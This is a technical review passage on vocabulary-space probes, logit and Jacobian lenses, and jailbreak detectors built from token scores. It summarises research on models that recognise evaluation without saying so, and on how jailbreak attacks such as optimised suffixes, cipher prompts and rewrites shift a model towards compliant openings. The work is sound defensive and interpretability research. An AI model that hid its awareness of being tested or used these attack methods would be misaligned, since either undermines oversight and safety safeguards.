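### Tests for a word list

The check that needs the least computation is to refit the probe on different samples, which doesn't require running the language model again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, refit on random halves of the data and keep the variables that the penalty selects in a large share of the runs. To show why this is needed, they used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium and scrambled the values for all but six genes, so that the scrambled genes could have no real connection with the outcome. A lasso with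 a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the usual way to optimise prediction, still selected 14 scrambled genes. Under stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unscrambled. A variant that also randomised the penalty put all six unscrambled genes ahead of the scrambled ones.

They also give a bound on the expected number of false selections:

E(false selections) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

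Here p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected per run on a half-sample, and π is the share of runs in which a variable must appear. With 32,000 tokens, 100 selections per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.39 tokens. It assumes that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, which is doubtful for tokens that come in correlated groups.

Correlated groups also cause the opposite problem. Every run may select one spelling of "Sorry", but if each spelling appears in only a third of the runs, none reaches 90%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often a run selects at least one variable from a related set. For a word list, the sets could be spelling variants, synonyms and translations. The probe should also be refitted on a second dataset, because half-samples of one dataset can't show the kind of change seen in "Sorry" between ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

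Deleting the listed words and refitting shows whether the probe needs them. If accuracy hardly changes, other tokens carry the same information, and the list is only one of several possible descriptions. Refitting on the listed words alone shows whether they are enough. This second test needs an equally long list of random tokens as a control, because a long list of arbitrary tokens can also classify well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar control with randomly chosen features.

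The same paper repeats its feature selection inside each fold of cross-validation, which matters a lot with a large vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens whose scores are independent noise and 200 prompts whose labels are split evenly, the best token will have a correlation of about 0.3 with the labels by chance. If someone picks tokens using all 200 prompts and then cross-validates the probe, the noise will look predictive.

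Control labels test how much a probe can learn when there is nothing meaningful to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary but fixed label that a probe can predict only by memorising it. For a toxicity probe, one could shuffle the labels among the prompts, refit the probe, and show people the resulting word list alongside the real one. If readers find an equally convincing explanation for the shuffled list, their explanation of the real list deserves little trust.

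### Whether sparse probes generalise better

Sparsity could also improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe on a few neurons has too little capacity to memorise accidental patterns. They expect sparse probes to work on neurons because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons likely to be meaningful. They see no such reason to expect individual coordinates of a hidden activation between layers to be meaningful. Token scores resemble neurons in this respect, because training raises or lowers each token's logit according to whether that token came next.

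The most thorough tests use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers label each direction, or feature, based on the texts that activate it most. Every weight in a probe on these features therefore has a label, as in a vocabulary-space probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary probes on 113 two-class tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose means differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1 logistic regression. The baselines were five methods that read the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly, including L2 logistic regression. To test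 whether SAE probes improved on these baselines, they added them to the five methods and chose the method with the best validation score for each task. SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC was slightly lower than when choosing among the five baselines alone.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement under harder conditions, whether there were as few as two training examples, only 5% of examples were in one class, or up to half the training labels were flipped. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

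Smith and colleagues tested how well probes for harmful requests transfer to new jailbreaks. They trained the probes on requests with and without certain jailbreaks, then tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. A dense probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features classified data like the training set almost perfectly, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the new jailbreaks, whereas the researchers had predicted that it would drop less.

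Part of the loss comes from the autoencoder, which does not rebuild activations perfectly. A dense probe on the rebuilt activations lost about 0.002 AUROC on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. This explanation doesn't apply to vocabulary-space probes, because raw token scores preserve nearly everything in the final activation. Smith and colleagues offer two other explanations that could apply. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and a misleading pattern in the training data may have its own feature, just as the real concept does. In the vocabulary, a token that opens a block of code could be such a feature if the toxic training prompts asked for code more often.

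Features taken from the unembedding matrix seem to be about as good for sparse probing as SAE features. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), they did worse mainly at small k, on two of four datasets. None of these experiments compares sparse and dense probes on token scores when the test data differ from the training data. Hu and colleagues' transfer tests used only the L1 version of MULI, so they can't show whether the penalty helps.

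Dense probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts in models that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Linear probes and SAEs fail on these combinations. Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each input to find the few concepts present, and it recovers them in the paper's toy example.

### The case for readable probes that lose on accuracy

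Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but point out that in all of the failed tests, researchers named a concept in advance and measured how well an SAE could detect or change it. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has named yet, such as what makes people click on a headline. By the same reasoning, a word list could be valuable for revealing an unexpected basis for a classification, even if a dense probe classifies more accurately.

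Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the dense probe, so its excellent results are partly due to the SAE.

A reader can also edit a list. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight SAE features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. In a probe for the phrase "living room", it put "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. A third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, apparently needed all eight. (The paper reports a gain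 of 0.077 from pruning there, but its conclusion makes sense only if this was a loss.)

A reader of the Google DeepMind results raised another objection to judging features by accuracy. The model's concept may differ slightly from the one the human labels define. A feature that captures the model's concept exactly would then score lower than a dense probe fitted to the labels, although it would reveal more about the model. The same could be true of a refusal word. If "Cannot" tracks what Llama 2 tends to refuse, it will miss prompts that ToxicChat's annotators called toxic but the model treats as harmless.

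Simpler methods can find the same things as readable features. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find misleading patterns and poor labels without an SAE, for instance by reading the texts on which a dense probe scored highest. Anyone with a dense toxicity probe can do the same, without having to ask which of several interchangeable words received the weight.

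## Word scores taken from earlier layers

Token scores at the final layer mostly concern the next token, which after a film review is likely to be a word like "The". An activation from a middle layer may summarise the text better, but the model applies the unembedding matrix, which produces token scores, only after the final layer. A lens maps an earlier activation to token scores. Any vocabulary-space probe can use these scores, while some jailbreak detectors instead track how the entropy of the scores changes from layer to layer.

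### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The simplest lens treats the activation h at a middle layer as if it were the final one:

logit lens scores = W_U norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so much of a late activation reaches the end unchanged. At earlier layers, the model may represent a concept along one direction and move it to another before the output, in which case the top tokens are often meaningless.

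The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates that move. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of a middle-layer activation would change each coordinate of the final activation, at the same position and at later ones. For each pair of positions this gives a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. They then average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

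J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens scores = W_U norm(J h)

Each layer has its own J, and setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word with effects specific to that prompt.

The two-word model, in which "good" has the row (1, 0) and "bad" has (−1, 0), shows the difference. This example leaves out norm. Suppose a middle layer represents praise with the second coordinate, and later layers swap the two coordinates, so J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A favourable review has the middle-layer activation h = (0.2, 3).

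| Lens | Vector multiplied by W_U | "good" | "bad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0.2, 3) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| J-lens | (3, 0.2) | 3 | −3 | 6 |

The logit lens reads the first coordinate, which at this layer has nothing to do with praise, so it favours "good" only by luck.

On real models, the J-lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

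In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's top tokens are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, they tend to name topics and intermediate results. In the last few layers, they switch to candidates for the next token.

### Lens scores and dense probes

Without norm, a weighted sum of J-lens scores is

w · (W_U J h) = (Jᵀ W_Uᵀ w) · h

so the probe is a linear probe on the middle layer with the direction u = Jᵀ W_Uᵀ w. This is the final-layer identity with one more matrix. Each token i now has the vector v_i = Jᵀ r_i in place of its row r_i, and u is the weighted sum of these vectors. In the example, weights of 1 on "good" and −1 on "bad" give W_Uᵀ w = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2). The score is u · h = 6, as in the table.

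Norm divides J h by its size, so the exact score is u · h divided by a positive number that varies between inputs. (Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can fold into W_U.) Dividing by a positive number does not change a score's sign, so a probe with no bias and a threshold of zero labels every input the same way with or without norm. With any other threshold, some inputs near the boundary may switch labels.

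If J and W_U both have full column rank, a probe on all the J-lens scores can express every linear probe on h. The lens then changes only which directions a probe can express using the scores of a few words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the token vectors in early layers vary mainly within a small subspace. Even with full rank, a probe on those layers would need very large weights to read anything outside that subspace.

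After training, one can compute u once and discard both matrices. The detector then needs only d multiplications per input, and it can run before the later layers have finished.

### Why a word's direction can match a concept

The algebra does not explain why the vector for "spider" should match the direction the model uses for spiders. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model that works through several steps before answering has to hold intermediate results in its activations. Many parts of the network may produce or use a concept such as basketball, and sharing one direction for it is efficient, much as programs share an interface.

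One of those uses is outputting the word. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before later text determines which of them it will need. In some continuations it outputs "basketball", so the derivative of that word's later logit should point roughly along the shared direction. Nanda also suggests a more speculative reason. Any direction would work if all parts of the network used it, but the output direction is a natural choice because training on different prompts keeps reinforcing it while other choices cancel out.

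The Jordan example also shows why the J-lens uses later positions. "Basketball" seldom comes immediately after "Jordan", but it may well come later. Nanda points out that in the original paper's comparisons, versions of the J-lens restricted to the next token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

By the same reasoning, the J-lens will miss some concepts. A model that splits numbers into digits has no token for twenty-two, though it probably has a direction for it. A concept that only one part of the network writes and only one part reads may not use a shared direction. Averaged Jacobians are also noisy. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

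Nanda and two collaborators found an example of this dependence on vocabulary in Qwen 3.6 27B, which has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including "what does it mean". These tokens scored highly on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse not marked as a poem. Subtracting their directions made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. A model without such tokens could have the same internal state, but the J-lens would have no score for it.

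Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the averaged Jacobian a statistical meaning. Let f(h) be the average of the final activations at the current and later positions. If the middle-layer activations have a Gaussian distribution, then

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. In one dimension, if f(h) = h³ and h is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the derivative 3h² averages 3, and the regression slope is also 3. But if h is always close to +1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, while the regression slope is about 1.

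The J-lens therefore approximates a linear forecast of the model's coming outputs, which is less accurate when activations are far from Gaussian or f is strongly curved. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink towards the final layer, which is consistent with the poor readings in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average's total size. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at revealing intermediate concepts.

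### Features taken from the unembedding matrix

Tokens are often awkward units for a probe. "Sorry" and "sorry" mean the same thing, but the probe's weight is split between them. A single token can also have unrelated meanings, as "bug" does for insects and software faults. One remedy is to build a dictionary of features from the rows of the unembedding matrix and select the probe's inputs from those features.

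*The Signs Were Always There* builds one such dictionary using only the signs of the coordinates. The method starts from a token such as "France", finds other tokens with similar patterns of plus and minus signs, and splits them into groups such as capitals and countries. A feature is the set of coordinates on which a group's signs agree, and its value for an activation is the share of those coordinates where the activation's sign matches the group's. If the group's pattern is (+, −, +, +) and the activation's signs are (+, −, −, +), the value is 0.75. A probe on these features is not linear in h, because the features depend only on the signs of h's coordinates and not on their magnitudes.

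*The Signs Were Always There* compares 16,000 of these features with the 16,384 features of a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) at a layer about three quarters of the way through Gemma 3 4B. The four datasets are news stories labeled by topic, Wikipedia articles by category, parliamentary speeches by language and short biographies by the person's occupation. For each class, the paper fits a logistic regression on the k features whose averages differ most between classes.

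| Features used (k) | Trained SAE | Unembedding dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% |

An SAE can learn a single feature for sports articles. The unembedding dictionary has only features for groups of related words, so the probe needs several to cover the same topic. With 20 features, the gap between the two is less than half a point. Building the dictionary required no training or text, although the probe still needs labelled examples. At layer 5, the same dictionary was three to seven points behind an SAE trained for that layer, as expected if early layers use different directions from the output. None of the four datasets tests sentiment.

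The paper's comparison with a dense probe uses toxicity labels on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings. A classifier that added up votes from the signs of the coordinates had a peak AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 across eight models, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for linear probes on the full activations. The classifier used the coordinates directly rather than a few dictionary features, so the result provides little evidence about sparsity.

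He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, train an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead. It approximates the row of token i as

r_i ≈ μ + Σ_j z_ij f_j

where μ is the average row, the f_j are feature directions that all tokens share, and at most 256 of the coefficients z_ij are non-zero for any token. Multiplying by an activation splits the token's logit into contributions from each feature. In a sentence about insects, insect features contribute more to the logit of "bug", and in a sentence about programming, software features do.

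They tested whether these contributions identify the sense of an ambiguous word in new sentences. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it in training. For each new sentence, they picked the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts each sense equally.

| Classifier | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
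|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full activation | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

A classifier restricted to eight features per sense scores 5 to 12 points lower than one that uses the full activation. The features also vary between training runs. When He and colleagues trained the dictionary several times with different random seeds, the tokens of one feature could be spread over several features in another run.

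### Scores for groups of words

A simpler way to handle synonyms is to list the words for a concept and take the logarithm of their total probability under the lens:

group score = log Σ p_i, summed over the words in the group

The logarithm of the sum of the words' exponentiated logits behaves like a soft maximum, so a high logit for any one word is enough to give the group a high score. If "test", "exam" and "evaluation" have logits of 2, 8 and 3, the group's score is 8.01, while the plain average of the logits is 4.3.

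Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used such scores to detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. This is hard to check because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. Each prompt is labelled by whether the sign appears in the answer.

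The lens and the comparison probes were fitted on the original model, so neither could learn what the sign meant. The group scores compared words about evaluation with words about deployment, averaged over the middle layers. The table shows the AUROC of the best group score and the best linear probe, both read just before the model began reasoning.

| Prompts | J-lens word groups | Linear probe |
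|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The word groups needed no labelled examples, whereas the probe learned from reasoning traces that another model had labelled. Both columns are optimistic because they show the best of 22 group scores and the best of ten probes, chosen using the same test labels they were evaluated on. The choice of words also matters a great deal, since another of the 22 group scores had a median of only 0.531.

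The BBH results deserve little weight because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On Triggers, a set of prompts designed to test evaluation awareness, neither method clearly beat guessing. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably detects unspoken evaluation awareness, even though their model responds to fairly obvious cues.

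In another test, fixed words performed far worse than trained probes. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied two models that plan a route through a grid and choose to move up, down, left or right. Choosing the direction whose token had the highest J-lens score gave a balanced accuracy of 26.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where guessing gives 25%. Linear probes at the same layers, applied at token positions with high group scores for direction words, reached 80.0% and 50.3%.

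The lens scores may still contain the information. If J has full rank, some set of weights on the whole vocabulary reproduces the 80% probe exactly. The scores of the four direction words alone predict the next move poorly, perhaps because many directions come up while a model plans.

The group score still helped show where to probe. Dimofte and colleagues trained a linear probe on random positions in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. It was 75.1% accurate where direction words scored highly and 65.5% accurate at random positions. Accuracy still rose with the group score after they excluded every written direction word and the two tokens on either side. Searching over layers and positions normally requires training a probe for each combination, and the group score can narrow that search without labels.

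### Information outside the strongest words

People reading lens scores usually look only at the top few tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues formalise this by approximating each activation as a sum of a few token vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part of activations accounts for at most 10% of their variance, so most of what a dense probe can use lies outside that part.

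A short word list also approximates a dense direction poorly. For questions with an unspoken intermediate answer, such as "China", Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a direction for that answer from average activations. The direction's J-space part, with 25 tokens, typically explained 10% to 15% of it, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.4. An ordinary sparse probe can also use negative weights, so it could do somewhat better. Yet swapping only the J-space part for another country's changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. A few words can therefore capture the part of a concept that the model uses for reasoning while missing most of the concept's representation.

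Relations between words are a harder case. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words, but a detector may need to tell them apart. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover who did what to whom from the activation at the end of the sentence. They compared the full activation with its J-space part, the remainder, and a projection onto an equal number of random directions. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

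| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part (16 tokens) | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Sixteen well-chosen word directions carried slightly less of this information than random ones. The limit applies to a person who reads the strongest words for each sentence, or to a probe that sees only those words. A probe with trained weights on every token's score avoids this limit because it could again reproduce the full-activation probe.

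The probes are highly accurate only on pairs of people seen in training, such as doctor and nurse. When a probe was trained on two pairs and tested on a third, accuracy at the same position fell to 28% for the full activation and 32% for the J-space part. Both are below chance, so neither probe had found a general direction for the person who acts. The J-space does matter to these relations in at least one model. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at the noun, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B's own accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

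Whether a label appears among the strongest words can depend on what the prompt asks for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model text with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the top J-lens tokens. When the prompt asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one example, and swapping them changed the answer. The model used the length in both cases, so a word-based probe on ordinary text may miss a property that the same probe would find if the prompt asked about it.

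### Sentiment without the strongest words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested which tasks depend on the J-space. At each token and across a band of layers, they removed the activation's projection onto each of the ten highest-scoring J-lens vectors. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and grammaticality judgements stayed at or near its normal level.

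A model can therefore tell a good review from a bad one without the strongest words in its middle layers. A probe that looks for "joy" or "dreadful" among the top J-lens tokens could lose its signal while the model still classifies the review correctly. Such words may also appear when the model does not use them for its answer. In a related experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the lens while a model continued a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" left the continuation in Spanish.

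The result is less of a problem for probes on answer words, because the experiment kept the directions for the ten tokens that the model was most likely to output. If the model was about to answer "positive", the direction for "positive" probably stayed in place, and such a probe would read that direction. Removing ten directions also leaves thousands of dimensions untouched, so a probe with learned weights on the whole vocabulary might still recover the sentiment. Testing this would require training these probes before and after the removal, with the answer words among the removed directions.

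### Changing the fitting text or the model

Two J-lenses for the same layer of the same model can rank different words first if they are fitted on text in different languages. He and colleagues fitted lenses on English and on Chinese web text and applied them to identical activations. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese word for London first.

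On Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens from the English and Chinese lenses differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on at most 10%. The disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses is partly superficial, because in about 60% of these cases the same feature of the unembedding dictionary contributed most to both top tokens.

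A fixed-word probe's score for "London" therefore depends on the text used to fit the lens as well as on the input. A probe with trained weights can compensate for differences between lenses. If two lenses have matrices J₁ and J₂, training can find different weights w₁ and w₂ that define the same classifier, with J₁ᵀ W_Uᵀ w₁ = J₂ᵀ W_Uᵀ w₂. The two word lists may then be in different languages, and neither reliably indicates the language in which the model represents the concept.

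The fitting method also affects which tokens score highest. He and colleagues compared a J-lens with a linear-regression lens on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same English texts for both, and the top tokens differed on 49% to 92% of prompts. Nanda prefers Jacobians because a regression also picks up whatever later layers usually compute from a concept. According to Yan and colleagues' result, the two methods would agree if they had the same target and the activations were Gaussian, so the advantage of Jacobians must come from a different target or from non-Gaussian activations.

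On GPT-2, the J-lens does worse than the logit lens, the simpler method it was meant to improve. In a small replication with up to 150 fitting texts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further on, a task that should have suited it better. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and both models are tiny by current standards, so these results may not hold for larger models.

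Nanda's team had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and partly reproduced those on telling a model to keep a concept in mind. They failed to reproduce the results on rhyming poems and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. Checking the lens on a new model before building a probe on it need not take much computation, because in the original paper's tests, a lens fitted on ten prompts was almost as good as one fitted on 1,000.

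## Detecting jailbreaks from output scores

Jailbreaks are hard to catch with a detector that relies on a model's tendency to refuse, because the attacker is trying to remove that tendency. Many automated attacks search for an input that maximizes the probability of a compliant opening. A successful search raises the probability of words like "Sure" and lowers that of words like "Sorry". MULI catches 81% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, but only a quarter of the toxic prompts are jailbreaks.

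*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions that it answered. The first word of the reply differed in about 90% of pairs, so successful attacks usually change the output at the position that a first-token probe reads.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked how strongly a model favored compliance over refusal throughout its reply. Their score is the average logit of compliance words minus that of refusal words. It is close to a vocabulary-space probe with fixed weights, except that it averages only the ten highest logits in each list. The score stayed positive in 92% of successful jailbreaks and 50% of failed ones. The score averaged over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.77.

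They then used the score to stop replies in which refusal words took the lead early. Across four models and three categories of attack, this cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain benign questions. It stopped almost all attacks that wrap the request in a fictional template, but it had no effect on attacks spread over several turns on any of the four models.

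An attack that hides the refusal at the output may still leave traces elsewhere. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern of activations at earlier layers and positions that often persists when the final refusal signal is gone. The detectors below look for other traces in the token scores. Candogan and colleagues use the spread of probability over the leading tokens. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence in its first token. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncertainty of predictions at middle layers. None of these three methods is a linear vocabulary-space probe, though *SelfGrader* comes closer to being one.

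| Detector | Features | Classifier | Fixed weight for each token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candogan and colleagues | 50 highest-ranked scores at five reply positions | Nonlinear support vector machine | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Highest first-token probability | One threshold | No |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Trend in entropy along the prompt | One score, no threshold set | No |
| *SelfGrader* | Probabilities of 101 number tokens | Fixed weights and a threshold | Yes, but on probabilities |

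### The shape of the score distribution

After a benign prompt, one or two tokens usually have most of the probability at the start of the reply. Candogan and colleagues observed that after successful jailbreaks, the probability is spread over more tokens. Their method, Single-Pass Detection, takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five reply positions, from most to least likely, and uses −log p for each as a feature. If the top three probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02, the first three features are 0.11, 3.0 and 3.9. For a flatter distribution of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, they are 0.92, 1.2 and 2.3.

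Each of the 250 features corresponds to a rank rather than a particular token. The first is the score of the most likely token, whether that is "Sure" or "Sorry", so the classifier cannot be interpreted as a list of words. The scores at positions two to five also depend on tokens the model has already generated. The detector therefore uses the start of the reply as well as the prompt, although Candogan and colleagues count the whole process as one forward pass.

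They offer a partial explanation of why attacks disturb the scores. An attack that minimises −log p for a target token has the gradient

∂loss/∂z_t = p_t − 1 for the target, and p_t for every other token

so a lower loss goes with a higher logit for the target and lower logits for the rest. The attacker can change only the prompt, not the logits directly, and Candogan and colleagues present this as motivation rather than proof. A drop shared by all tokens would also be invisible to their detector, which works on probabilities.

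The classifier is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which compares a new feature vector H with stored training examples H_n:

s = Σ_n a_n exp(−γ‖H − H_n‖²) + b

The coefficients a_n are positive for attacks and negative for benign prompts, and the examples closest to the input have the most influence. A later variant in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives every vocabulary item its own feature, the sum of its probabilities over the first few positions, but keeps the radial kernel. It would be a vocabulary-space probe if it used a weighted sum of these features instead of the kernel.

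Candogan and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded against the target model. The table gives the share of these attacks that their method detected. They measured false positive rates on 400 general instructions and 2,000 factual questions.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 99.8% caught | 99.0% caught |
| Genetic-algorithm prompts | 100% caught | 95.8% caught |
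| Rewrites by an attacking model | Not tested | 79.3% caught |
| Persuasive rewrites | Not tested | 84.0% caught (of 25) |
| General instructions | 0.25% flagged | 12.5% flagged |
| Factual questions | 0% flagged | 11.7% flagged |

The detector works very well on Llama 2. On Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, a service using it would block about one benign prompt in eight. The gap between the two models is wider when there are few labelled examples. With one training example of each attack, the detector caught 97% of attacks on Llama 2 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, but 76% on Vicuna with a false positive rate of 23%. On Llama 3, with 34 attacks in the training set, it caught 98% of optimised suffixes and 85% of model-written rewrites, and flagged about 2% of benign prompts.

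### Confidence in the first token

Free Jailbreak Detection reduces the whole distribution to one number. Chen and colleagues put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's prompt, divide the first-token logits by a temperature τ, and take the highest probability:

confidence = max_i exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The detector flags a prompt if the confidence falls below a threshold. A jailbreak should make the model less confident about how to begin its response, because it either gives the model conflicting objectives or falls outside its training data. The instruction is meant to raise the model's confidence on benign prompts, with less effect on jailbreaks because they take up most of the model's attention.

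Temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. Chen and colleagues give the example of logits (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8). At τ = 1 the top probabilities are 73% and 79%, and at τ = 2 they are 62% and 58%. The second falls further because two other tokens gain substantial probability instead of one. Chen and colleagues chose each model's temperature on training data, so the method needs some labelled prompts even though it has no weights to learn.

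The table shows the AUROC as they add each part, for prompts from a genetic algorithm and for requests in cipher.

| Attack | Version | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Confidence alone | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| Genetic algorithm | With instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| Genetic algorithm | With instruction and temperature | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |
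| Cipher | Confidence alone | 0.921 | 0.640 | 0.483 |
| Cipher | With instruction | 0.968 | 0.857 | 0.817 |
| Cipher | With instruction and temperature | 0.990 | 0.863 | 0.830 |

Vicuna's AUROC of 0.162 contradicts the method's basic assumption, since the model was more confident on the attack than on the benign prompt in 84% of pairs. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.838, better than the finished method's 0.796, but would ruin detection of ciphers on the same model. Low confidence is therefore not a general sign of a jailbreak, and most of the method's success on Vicuna comes from the added instruction.

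The wording of that instruction also affects detection. On Llama 2 7B, all four alternative wordings that Chen and colleagues tried improved detection of genetic-algorithm prompts, but three of them made detection of ciphers slightly worse than it was with no instruction.

The detector's false positive rates are high for a filter. At the paper's thresholds, it caught 93% of genetic-algorithm prompts on Llama 2 7B but also flagged 13% of benign prompts. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 68% and flagged 23% of benign prompts. It did better on ciphers, catching 98% with a 4% false positive rate on Llama 2 and 84% with a 20% false positive rate on Vicuna. On Vicuna, it caught 62% of prompts with unreadable optimised suffixes, with a 28% false positive rate. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 97% of those prompts with a 4% false positive rate,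 but it is nearly useless against ciphers.

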